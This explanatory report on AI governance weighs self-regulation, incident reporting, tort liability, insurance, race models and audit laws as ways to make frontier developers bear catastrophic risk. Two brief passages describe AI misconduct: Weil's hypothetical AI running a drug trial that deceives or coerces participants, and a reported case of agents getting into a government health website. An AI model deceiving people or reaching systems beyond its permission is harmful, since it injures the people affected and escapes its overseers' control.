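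But a small number of actors helps only if they are not competing for the same customers. Boeing and Airbus were only two companies, but each lost sales to the other. In this respect, AI developers are more like Boeing and Airbus than like the nuclear operators, and they have more secrets to protect. Victor expects few of them to lend key staff to a common inspectorate, and suggests hiring from the many engineers who worry about safety. The National Commission foresaw a similar problem with secrets in the oil industry.

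AI has had visible failures, but Victor doubts that any so far is serious enough to produce an AI equivalent of INPO. Three Mile Island injured no one, but it led to INPO because careful operators suffered for another company's mistake. There is little sign yet that the incidents of 2026 have hurt other AI developers in that way.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that a major AI accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, which would give developers a strong shared interest in preventing one. But customers can often tell products apart when it comes to everyday faults, so these mostly affect the reputation of the company responsible. A shared reputation can also tempt companies to rely on everyone else's good behaviour. Nuclear operators overcame this temptation after the Three Mile Island accident by inspecting each other, but they had done much less before it,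 even though they already shared a reputation.

AI development has no equivalent of the CFC substitutes that helped to save the ozone layer. A developer that holds back a powerful model has no safer product that does the same work, so it loses the revenue.

It also lacks a strong regulator in the background, at least in the United States, where no agency licenses frontier developers, so none can threaten to withdraw a licence. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. In December its signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

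*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. Their model is the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but that body answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2004, the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, but its chairman abandoned the programme as "fundamentally flawed" during the 2008 financial crisis.

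Confidential reporting looks like the easiest of the three successes to copy, because it needs neither a substitute product nor an agreement between rivals. Recent AI laws instead make reporting a legal duty for companies. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California already requires reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In New York, the reports go to a state that can also fine the companies, and pilots refused to report to the FAA when it could penalize them in a similar way.

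A legal duty to report may work for incidents that outsiders would discover anyway, but it is less likely to bring in near misses. Only a few engineers may know about a near miss, and they may fear their employer more than the state, so they would need protection from dismissal and lawsuits as well as from fines. Australia has come closest to offering such protection. After OpenAI's agents got into a government health website, an official review recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. The government accepted the recommendation. However, the plans for a frontier AI regulator that it announced in November 2026 do not yet limit how officials may use what companies report, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

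## Can liability and insurance make developers pay for risk?

No American agency licenses frontier developers, but people they injure can sue them. These lawsuits mostly come under tort law, which covers wrongs other than broken contracts, such as car crashes and faulty products. Companies buy insurance against the lawsuits they expect, which gives insurers an interest in how carefully their customers behave.

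### How a lawsuit changes a decision

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $2 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm to strangers. Without liability, that harm is an externality, and the developer saves $2 million by skipping the precaution. If the developer has to pay for the harm it causes, skipping the precaution adds $5 million in expected damages, so it takes the precaution. It would still refuse an $8 million precaution with the same benefit, and rightly, because that precaution would cost $3 million more than the harm it prevents.

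In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, says liability's key advantage is that the government doesn't have to know which precautions work. Even the leading developers don't know yet, but they have most of the expertise. He wants a developer with doubts about a system to consider waiting six months for better ways to inspect it. Liability works best when the harm is concentrated on a few victims, and a tax may work better when the harm is spread thinly over many people, as with air pollution.

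Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He doesn't oppose regulation but wants any new statute to explicitly preserve the right to sue, because judges sometimes interpret regulation as replacing it.

Under negligence, the usual rule, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes it pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are dynamite and a pet tiger, whose owners owe compensation even if they took reasonable precautions.

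The difference between negligence and strict liability matters most when reasonable care doesn't prevent the harm. Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, and releasing its model would earn it $20 million but still cause an expected $30 million of harm to outsiders. It owes nothing under negligence, so it releases the model. Strict liability would make it pay for the harm, leaving it with an expected loss of $10 million, so it would wait until the model is safer.

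Negligence is also hard to prove. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the victim has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that not building the system doesn't count. Courts judge care largely by the industry's best practices, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a paper from December 2025. So if competition leads every developer to skip the same test, skipping it may look reasonable.

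Weil thinks courts could apply strict liability by treating the training and release of unpredictable AI systems as "abnormally dangerous", like blasting. State legislatures could also require them to. But a developer captures only part of the good its product does, so if it has to pay for all of the harm, it may hold back a product that would have done more good than harm.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

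A firm is judgment-proof when it can't pay for the full harm it might cause. Suppose a developer with $500 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is a thousandth of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, which is 5% of the expected harm.

A precaution that halved this risk would be worth $5 billion to society but only $0.25 billion to the developer. If it cost $1 billion, a purely self-interested developer would not take it, even under strict liability.

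Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI probably lies in disasters for which nobody could collect damages. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to bring a claim or hear it. Ordinary insurance covers little of this harm. On AXRP, Weil says that current policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, which would pay for roughly 1,000 deaths at about $10 million per life, a figure that American regulators use.

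### Charging for disasters that did not happen

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, from smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own losses, to reflect how much worse things could have been. He gives this formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

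*S* is one victim's punitive award. *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system. *C*ₚ is the victim's loss, and *C*ₜ is the total expected loss from accidents that the developer could pay for.

*E*ₚ measures how closely the victim's injury is related to the larger danger. If precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E*ₚ is 1. If the same precautions reduce that risk by 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average across all the accidents the developer could pay for.

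Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some become ill. He also supposes that the system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the expected loss from that risk, *N*, is $80 billion.

Suppose the trial does $100 million of harm, half through deception and half through mistakes about doses. Suppose also that only precautions against deception would make extinction less likely. *E*ₚ is then 1 for the deceived patients and 0 for the others, and the average is 0.5. A deceived patient who lost $1 million would get punitive damages of $80 billion × 1/100 × 1/0.5, or $1.6 billion. Patients harmed by dosing mistakes would get ordinary compensation but no punitive damages. The punitive awards add up to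 $80 billion, the full value of *N*.

Preventing the dosing mistakes would have saved the developer $50 million in compensation but nothing in punitive damages. To reduce the punitive damages, it would have had to make extinction less likely or prevent every accident that could lead to a lawsuit. Weil recognises that the second option is a loophole, because a company might eliminate the small accidents and leave their dangerous cause in place.

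A more basic difficulty is that developers pay nothing unless a smaller accident comes first. Suppose only one in ten systems as dangerous as this one produces such an accident. If the awards total $80 billion each time, the developer expects to pay $8 billion for $80 billion of expected harm. The formula, read strictly, corrects for this, because *C*ₜ is the loss expected in advance, which would be $10 million instead of $100 million. The awards would then total $800 billion, which would bankrupt most companies, so the judgment-proof problem returns.

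Weil accepts that his framework would work poorly if developers expected few accidents that warn of worse ones. He would therefore also require developers to carry insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, has to approve the risk.

Courts are unlikely to adopt the scheme on their own. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on injuries that never happened. The Constitution also limits how far punitive damages can exceed ordinary damages, and in the example they are 1,600 times the deceived patient's loss. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely to act, and they could announce the rule before the first accident.

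*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that the change would affect all of tort law and give developers only a noisy signal about what to fix. Weil had argued on AXRP a few months earlier that juries' estimates can be rough as long as they aren't biased. That argument is less reassuring when experts disagree so widely. If the jury believed an expert who put the chance of extinction at one in 10,000, the damages in the example would rise from $80 billion to $8 trillion.

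Anyone who sues also has to establish who caused the harm. One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it. In most American states, Weil says, a victim could collect full damages from any company found responsible, which could then seek contributions from the others. The cause is harder to establish when many AI systems interact. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that developers would probably escape liability for harms from these interactions unless the law changed.

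### How insurers might regulate developers

A developer that would go bankrupt in a disaster has little reason to insure against one, so the law would have to require it. The developer then pays for part of the possible loss in advance, through its premiums. Suppose $2 billion of cover costs 5% a year, or $100 million, and the insurer lowers the rate to 3% if the developer isolates its test systems properly. Doing so saves the developer $40 million a year in premiums, even if no accident ever happens.

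Insurers can also refuse to cover a customer, exclude particular risks or insist on precautions. Some cybersecurity insurers require customers to use more than a password to log in. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear operators' liability to the public, employs nuclear engineers, inspects their plants and charges more for plants it rates as riskier.

Nuclear insurers seem to have judged the danger well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

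*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects this and other evidence and concludes that insurance is most useful against rare catastrophes that harm people other than customers. In the studies it cites, insurance reduced disasters such as leaks from storage tanks, but had weak or even harmful effects on frequent, minor pollution. Its author, Trout, works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it didn't fund the research.

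Insurance can also make customers careless, because someone else will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers don't always overcome it. They may underprice a new risk to win customers and collect data. They also have less reason to make a customer safer if a rival insurer can then offer that customer a lower price. A reactor at Three Mile Island melted down even though its operator had liability insurance.

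Under negligence liability, insurers can save money by helping customers win lawsuits instead of preventing accidents. Some cybersecurity insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. An insurer that covers a whole industry may want the industry's safety standards to stay low, since courts use them to decide what counts as reasonable care. Strict liability removes most of these incentives.

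Insurers also fail when they haven't imagined the risk. Neither they nor governments foresaw the attacks of September 11, 2001, and commercial policies had usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold.

### Are the largest AI developers judgment-proof?

The textbook reason for compulsory insurance is that companies may be judgment-proof, meaning that they can't pay all the damages they owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that this isn't the main distortion for large AI developers. The finding is compatible with the $10 trillion example because it concerns whether they could pay $20 billion, about the most that a company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much, since each has net assets in the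 hundreds of billions.

Adding $20 billion of insurance to the example developer's $500 billion would let it pay for 5.2% of the harm instead of 5%. The largest developers are therefore judgment-proof against the worst disasters, and private insurance can barely change that.

It could matter more for smaller companies. According to the 2025 paper, a $20 billion bill might bankrupt Mistral or Cohere, but it was unclear whether it would bankrupt OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion. OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by March 2026, according to Reuters (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, September 2026). A high valuation makes it easier to raise money, but investors might withdraw after a disaster.

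*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure losses beyond the limit of private insurance and charge developers premiums based on risk. The government couldn't pay anyone after human extinction, but the premiums would still discourage developers from risking it. They would work much like a Pigouvian tax and be as hard to set.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* places more weight on the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that rivals can copy. An insurer that covers several developers isn't competing in that race and can use the same research to make all of them safer. The evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is suggestive. It includes press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority.

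The paper recommends requiring a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. A developer couldn't use an insurer that it alone owns, because that insurer would do little to restrain it. A broader requirement of around $100 million would mostly rearrange existing policies.

Insurers might not sell the larger policies voluntarily. Conversations with insurers suggested that a few might cover several hundred million dollars for a premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, but that the market would probably fail for coverage much above $500 million. If they don't sell these policies, the government could encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, owned jointly by its customers, or force existing insurers to share the risk.

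### What the Price-Anderson Act did for nuclear power

In the early days of nuclear power, American electricity companies were largely unwilling to build plants without affordable insurance, and nobody offered it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, directed the public's claims to them, limited their liability and provided government support for losses above their cover. Insurers pooled their money to provide the insurance, so no single insurer had to bear the cost of a whole accident. In 1975, Congress added a second layer of cover, to which every operator must contribute after a major accident at any plant.

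Suppose each of 50 operators buys $0.5 billion of insurance and must contribute up to $0.1 billion after an accident at any of them. The insurance pays the first $0.5 billion and the operators together pay up to $5 billion more, so $5.5 billion is available. If the law caps liability at that amount, victims of a larger accident have to rely on the government for the rest.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for AI events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. Developers' liability would be strict, limited and exclusive. Exclusive liability means only the developer pays, even if another company contributed to the harm. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers could concentrate their money on fewer policies.

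A liability cap affects a small electricity company and a giant AI developer very differently. If the law limited the $500 billion developer's liability to $20 billion, its expected payment would fall from $0.5 billion to $20 million, which is 0.2% of the expected harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a high enough cap would do little damage, because beyond some point extra liability probably doesn't make companies more careful. If that is wrong, a cap would remove most of the deterrent.

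The shared second layer also improved safety less than one might expect. It gave nuclear operators a financial stake in each other's safety, but they paid nothing until there was an accident, and they began inspecting each other only after Three Mile Island. A proposal in Lawfare for "shared residual liability" among frontier AI firms may have the same weakness. Charging the firms regular premiums would make the danger harder for them to ignore.

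### Where the law stands in late 2026

The federal government has rejected sweeping new AI legislation. A White House task force held its first meeting in the last week of October 2026. Its job includes deciding whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Without new legislation, most victims would still have to prove negligence.

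The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating whether AI companies have engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. An official confirmed the investigation, which could lead to civil penalties, on September 30, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later, the FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

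The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic run to more than 50 pages each and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also a vice chair of the White House task force, has suggested that developers should be liable for any harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. This would resemble strict liability.

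In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's risks to young people's safety and mental health, alleging that the company broke consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Even if the states win, the case may not establish what a developer owes to people who never used its product, which is the harder question for catastrophic risk.

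In late 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reported that more insurers were excluding AI risks, and that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. At the same time, start-ups and established companies such as Munich Re were selling cover designed for AI, though only for small and medium-sized accidents. Older policies often don't mention AI, and courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour. But standard policies almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the largest AI risks remain mostly uninsured.

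### Does liability slow a race?

A cost that falls equally on every developer doesn't by itself make care more attractive. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cutting safety raises a developer's payoff by 2 if its rival is careful and by 1 if its rival is careless. A flat premium lowers every payoff by the same amount, so both gains stay the same.

An expected liability of 3 outweighs both gains if it falls only on developers that cut safety. But a developer that can pay for only 5% of the harm counts that liability as 0.15, so it keeps cutting safety.

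Liability therefore slows a race only if what a developer pays depends on what it does. Insurers may struggle to judge how careful each AI developer is, and may instead base premiums on its size and the industries it serves. Even premiums set this way could discourage a developer from releasing a product as widely or as soon. Weil's proposal to require more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities would have a similar effect.

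Liability also doesn't remove the reward for winning the race. In Gan's model, developers that take into account all the danger they add to the shared hazard still go much faster than they would under a common rule. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that penalties for unsafe deployment work only if they are large enough. A start-up that is running out of money may fear falling behind this year much more than a lawsuit that might never come.

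Compulsory insurance could do more if insurers were free to refuse coverage. Under Weil's proposal, a developer couldn't train or release an advanced system until it found an insurer willing to cover it at a price it could afford. If one insurer covered every frontier developer, its conditions would apply to all of them, so meeting the conditions wouldn't put any developer behind an insured rival. A mutual insurer could play this role, but its customers elect its board, and developers in a hurry would share an interest in loosening the conditions. A rival beyond the reach of the law wouldn't need a policy.

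## What can audits, fines and subsidies change?

A lawsuit requires a victim, but a regulator can inspect a developer, fine it or pay it to be careful before anyone gets hurt. Whether this makes people better off depends on the size of the penalty or payment compared with the reward for winning the race, and on whether the precaution was worth the delay. Han, a computer scientist, and several colleagues have studied both questions using the game that Fernández Domingos and Han later tested on volunteers.

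### When regulation helps, and when it only slows things down

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of 100 steps between two developers. As in the experiment, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. Precautions cost 1 a round, and the two developers share sales worth 4 a round. The prize is 10,000, which they split if they tie. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

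Spread over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, so sales and the cost of precautions hardly matter. Leaving them out, and assuming a 60% chance of a setback, gives these average payoffs per round, with A's first:

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A is unsafe** | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time the safe one would need, which is worth 150 a round. It has only a 40% chance of keeping the prize, so its expected payoff is 60, still more than the 50 each developer would get if both were safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which both developers choose to be unsafe and get 30 each. A rule that made both of them safe would therefore help them.

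At other levels of risk, such a rule may be unnecessary or harmful. If *s* is the speed of an unsafe developer, the two are better off both being safe when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*. But copying leads them to be safe only when it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer can win the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins only half, and only from another safe one. For *s* = 1.5, the two formulas give these ranges:

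| Chance of a setback | Better for the two developers | What copying leads to | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful, because it slows work that was worth the risk |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Unnecessary |

The middle range contains both games introduced at the start, an assurance game above about 67% and a prisoner's dilemma below that.

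The lowest range may be too wide, because the model includes only the developers' losses. With a 20% chance of a setback, two unsafe developers get 60 each and two safe ones get 50 each, so a safety rule counts as over-regulation in the model. If a setback also did outsiders harm worth ten times the prize, the same arithmetic would lower the first boundary from 33% to about 3%. For a technology that could cause a catastrophe, there may be very few cases in which requiring care does more harm than good.

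In each round, an unsafe developer may also be found out and lose that round's sales. In a race of 100 steps this has little effect, because the developer loses at most 4 while pursuing a prize worth 150 a round. Losing its sales in all later rounds as well doesn't change the result. If the race takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round and developers depend on their sales. Monitoring then becomes a strong deterrent, and Han and colleagues find that it can even make developers too cautious when the risk is low. A penalty on current income therefore works on a company that depends on that income, but has little effect on one that expects to win an enormous prize soon.

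Regulation helps under a wider range of conditions when there are more developers, because one unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones. That range narrows when some developers have more influence than others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds much less unsafe development when a few firms compete with many others and most compete with only a few. It suggests that regulators could concentrate on the best-connected firms, which seems more useful advice for the thousands of companies that build products on AI models than for a handful of frontier developers.

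### Punishing unsafe developers or rewarding safe ones

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model safe developers that can give up some of their own speed to change a rival's. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff.

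In the range where regulation helps, punishment usually reduces unsafe development more than reward does. If it is strong enough, it can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. They lower the upper boundary from 1 − 1/(3*s*) to 1 − (1 + *gain* − *cost*)/(3*s*), so a reward that adds 1 to the recipient's speed (*gain*) and takes 0.5 from the giver's (*cost*) lowers it from 78% to 67%. Rewards also encourage free-riding, because a safe developer does better by accepting them and never giving any.

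When the risk is low, strong punishment slows worthwhile work, but rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when regulators can establish early that the danger is high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

The model behind this advice assumes that a safe developer never has a setback, so speeding it up poses no danger. That assumption probably fails for frontier AI. In Gan's race model, every developer adds to the shared hazard, and most add more by going faster. The form of the reward therefore matters a great deal. Paying for safety research could reduce the danger, while giving a careful developer more chips might only help it race faster.

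### Cheaper chips and the safety tax

A safety tax is the extra spending, and any loss of performance, that a developer accepts to make an AI system safe. It is not a government tax. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) use the concept in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* to work out whether cheaper compute makes a race safer.

Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance. The production formulas are

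performance = *B* × (performance compute)^*β*

safety = *A* × (safety compute)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is. *α* and *β* measure how much each kind of work gains from extra compute. *θ* measures the safety tax, which is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety here means the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of avoiding one.

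Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and cheaper chips lead a developer to double both kinds of compute. This multiplies its safety by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). If *θ* is 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise from 9 to 10.7, and the chance from 90% to 91%. If *θ* is 2, the odds fall to 6.4 and the chance to 86%. Among identical developers, cheaper compute makes disaster less likely when *θ* is below *α*/*β* and more likely when it is above. Taxing or subsidising chips for the sake of safety therefore requires an estimate of *θ*, and nobody has a reliable one for frontier AI.

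A government could also subsidise just one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful. A small subsidy, however, can make disaster more likely. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the government does better to help a developer that believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival believes. Helping one that is only slightly more cautious often makes disaster more likely.

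Subsidising the developer that fears disaster less can even work better than subsidising the more fearful one. If the more fearful developer gets the subsidy, its rival cuts corners to keep up. Giving the subsidy to the less fearful developer lets it be more careful, and the other will not cut many corners in response. These patterns come from computer calculations at selected values, not mathematical proofs. The model also assumes that the prize stays the same however powerful the winning system is.

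A regulator could require a developer to move some of its compute into safety research, instead of making compute cheaper. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether that compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of capability research unchanged. If it comes from capability research instead, safety knowledge has more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that the research would have freed.

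In his main case, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% with no slowdown. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. Cutting research becomes more attractive when customers sacrifice more, because each further cut in service hurts them more. The model uses the same invented scenario as Gan's race model, but it has only one developer, and the regulator controls how that developer divides its compute. In the race model, developers that had to do more safety work also moved all their remaining compute into capability research.

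### When business customers pay for safety

Some companies would do some safety work without a regulator. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, it harms the agency's reputation but not the provider's. But an agency will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, so the provider also has a reason to invest in safety.

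The provider still tends to invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and receives only part of the benefit. The agencies tend to invest more than would maximise the whole industry's profit, since each hopes to gain an advantage over the others.

This division of labour affects what an audit can achieve. Suppose each agency wants its chatbot to have 100 units of safety training in total. If the provider supplies 40, the agency adds 60. If an audit forces the provider to supply 70, the agency adds only 30, and the chatbot is no safer. It becomes safer only if the provider has to supply more than 100. A moderate requirement may still save money, because the provider's training serves every agency. A minimum standard for the finished chatbot raises safety if it exceeds the level the agencies would have chosen.

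Tsoy finds that fines for accidents also increase investment but, like strict audits, reduce profits, so companies may stop using or selling the model. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but taxpayers have to fund them. Subsidies must also go to the right company. If the agencies are doing extra training of their own, subsidizing them makes the chatbots safer, whereas subsidizing the provider may just replace the agencies' work.

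The model assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. It also leaves out catastrophes, so it gives no reason to expect a travel agency to pay extra to make one less likely.

### What the actual rules reward

The European Union's AI Act has the largest fines of the rules considered here. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and tell a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act, the Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, up to a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

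American state laws mostly rely on developers' own reports. New York's RAISE Act requires safety plans and incident reports but no outside audit. Illinois added an audit requirement in July 2026 with SB 315, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from disclosure to independent verification. Developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the audits begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

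Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches, but neither became law that year. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow conflict-of-interest rules.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the government license competing private verifiers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this approach, says the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work did not hold up in practice. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft that called for twice-yearly audits, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

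| Rule | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What failure costs the developer | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission appoints its own experts; developers arrange their own tests | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No limit, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No limit; audits follow the calendar, not releases |
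| New York RAISE Act | No outside audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No limit |
| California SB 813 (2025 bill) | The developer would choose a state-approved body | Loss of protection in lawsuits | No limit |
| California AB 1405 (2025 bill) | Whoever orders the audit | Nothing directly; the bill regulates auditors | No limit |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Licensed private verifiers, presumably at the developer's expense | Fathom wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent | No limit |

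The fines look small compared with the gain from arriving earlier. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is about half an hour's income. The European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' income. In Gan's race model, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75% of what a developer has at stake. If that is $500 billion, the month is worth $13.75 billion. A developer that could save a month by skipping a test would then skip it even if it were certain to pay the European maximum.

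The Commission's power to restrict an AI model may be a better deterrent. It resembles the punishment that Han and colleagues modelled, because both delay the developer instead of charging it a fee. But a company barred from selling a model in Europe could still use it for research and sell it elsewhere.

Illinois's audits might do more through publicity than through fines. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists requirements to report and publish audit results, which would give customers and insurers information to act on. But the auditors check whether developers comply with their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which developers must also publish (DLA Piper, 2026). A developer can pass more easily by promising less, so the audits could encourage modest promises. The FRONTIER Act would instead hold developers to a single public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk",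 in Fathom's words. That avoids the problem if verifiers can agree on what "adequate" means.

The federal bill could also displace the state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the version introduced in July would override, for three years, state rules on how companies build AI models. By December, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it to override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. This requirement comes closer than the other rules to addressing what is speeding up AI development, but it would let outsiders see the acceleration without limiting it. The bill has not become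 law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

### Can developers choose a lenient auditor?

An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to pass that developer. Boeing's aircraft certification showed how badly checks can fail when the people doing them work for a company in a hurry. Illinois requires auditors to be independent of the developer, but the developer still hires them.

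Paying auditors for every violation they find can leave them little reason to invest in good tests, as Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) show in *Both eyes open*. In their model, AI companies see how good their private regulator is before deciding whether to be safe. If the regulator invests in good tests, companies choose to be safe, so it finds no violations and earns no bounty. They recommend paying regulators whether or not they find violations, except when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

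Suppose, using invented numbers, that good tests cost an auditor 1 and the fee is 3. With a bounty, an auditor that buys the tests deters every violation, so it collects nothing and loses 1, while a careless auditor breaks even. With the recommended scheme, the good auditor makes 2. The careless one makes 3 if nobody discovers what it missed and nothing if somebody does, so carelessness is more profitable unless the government discovers more than a third of the failures. This is why Bova and colleagues insist that the government still needs strong monitoring of its own. The FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke a verifier's licence also depends on such monitoring, and with catastrophic risks, the failure might be discovered only when the catastrophe happens.

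A more direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing their auditors or paying them directly. Each developer could pay into a common fund, which the state could use to pay auditors it assigns at random. An auditor's future income would no longer depend on pleasing the company it inspects.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a reform of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

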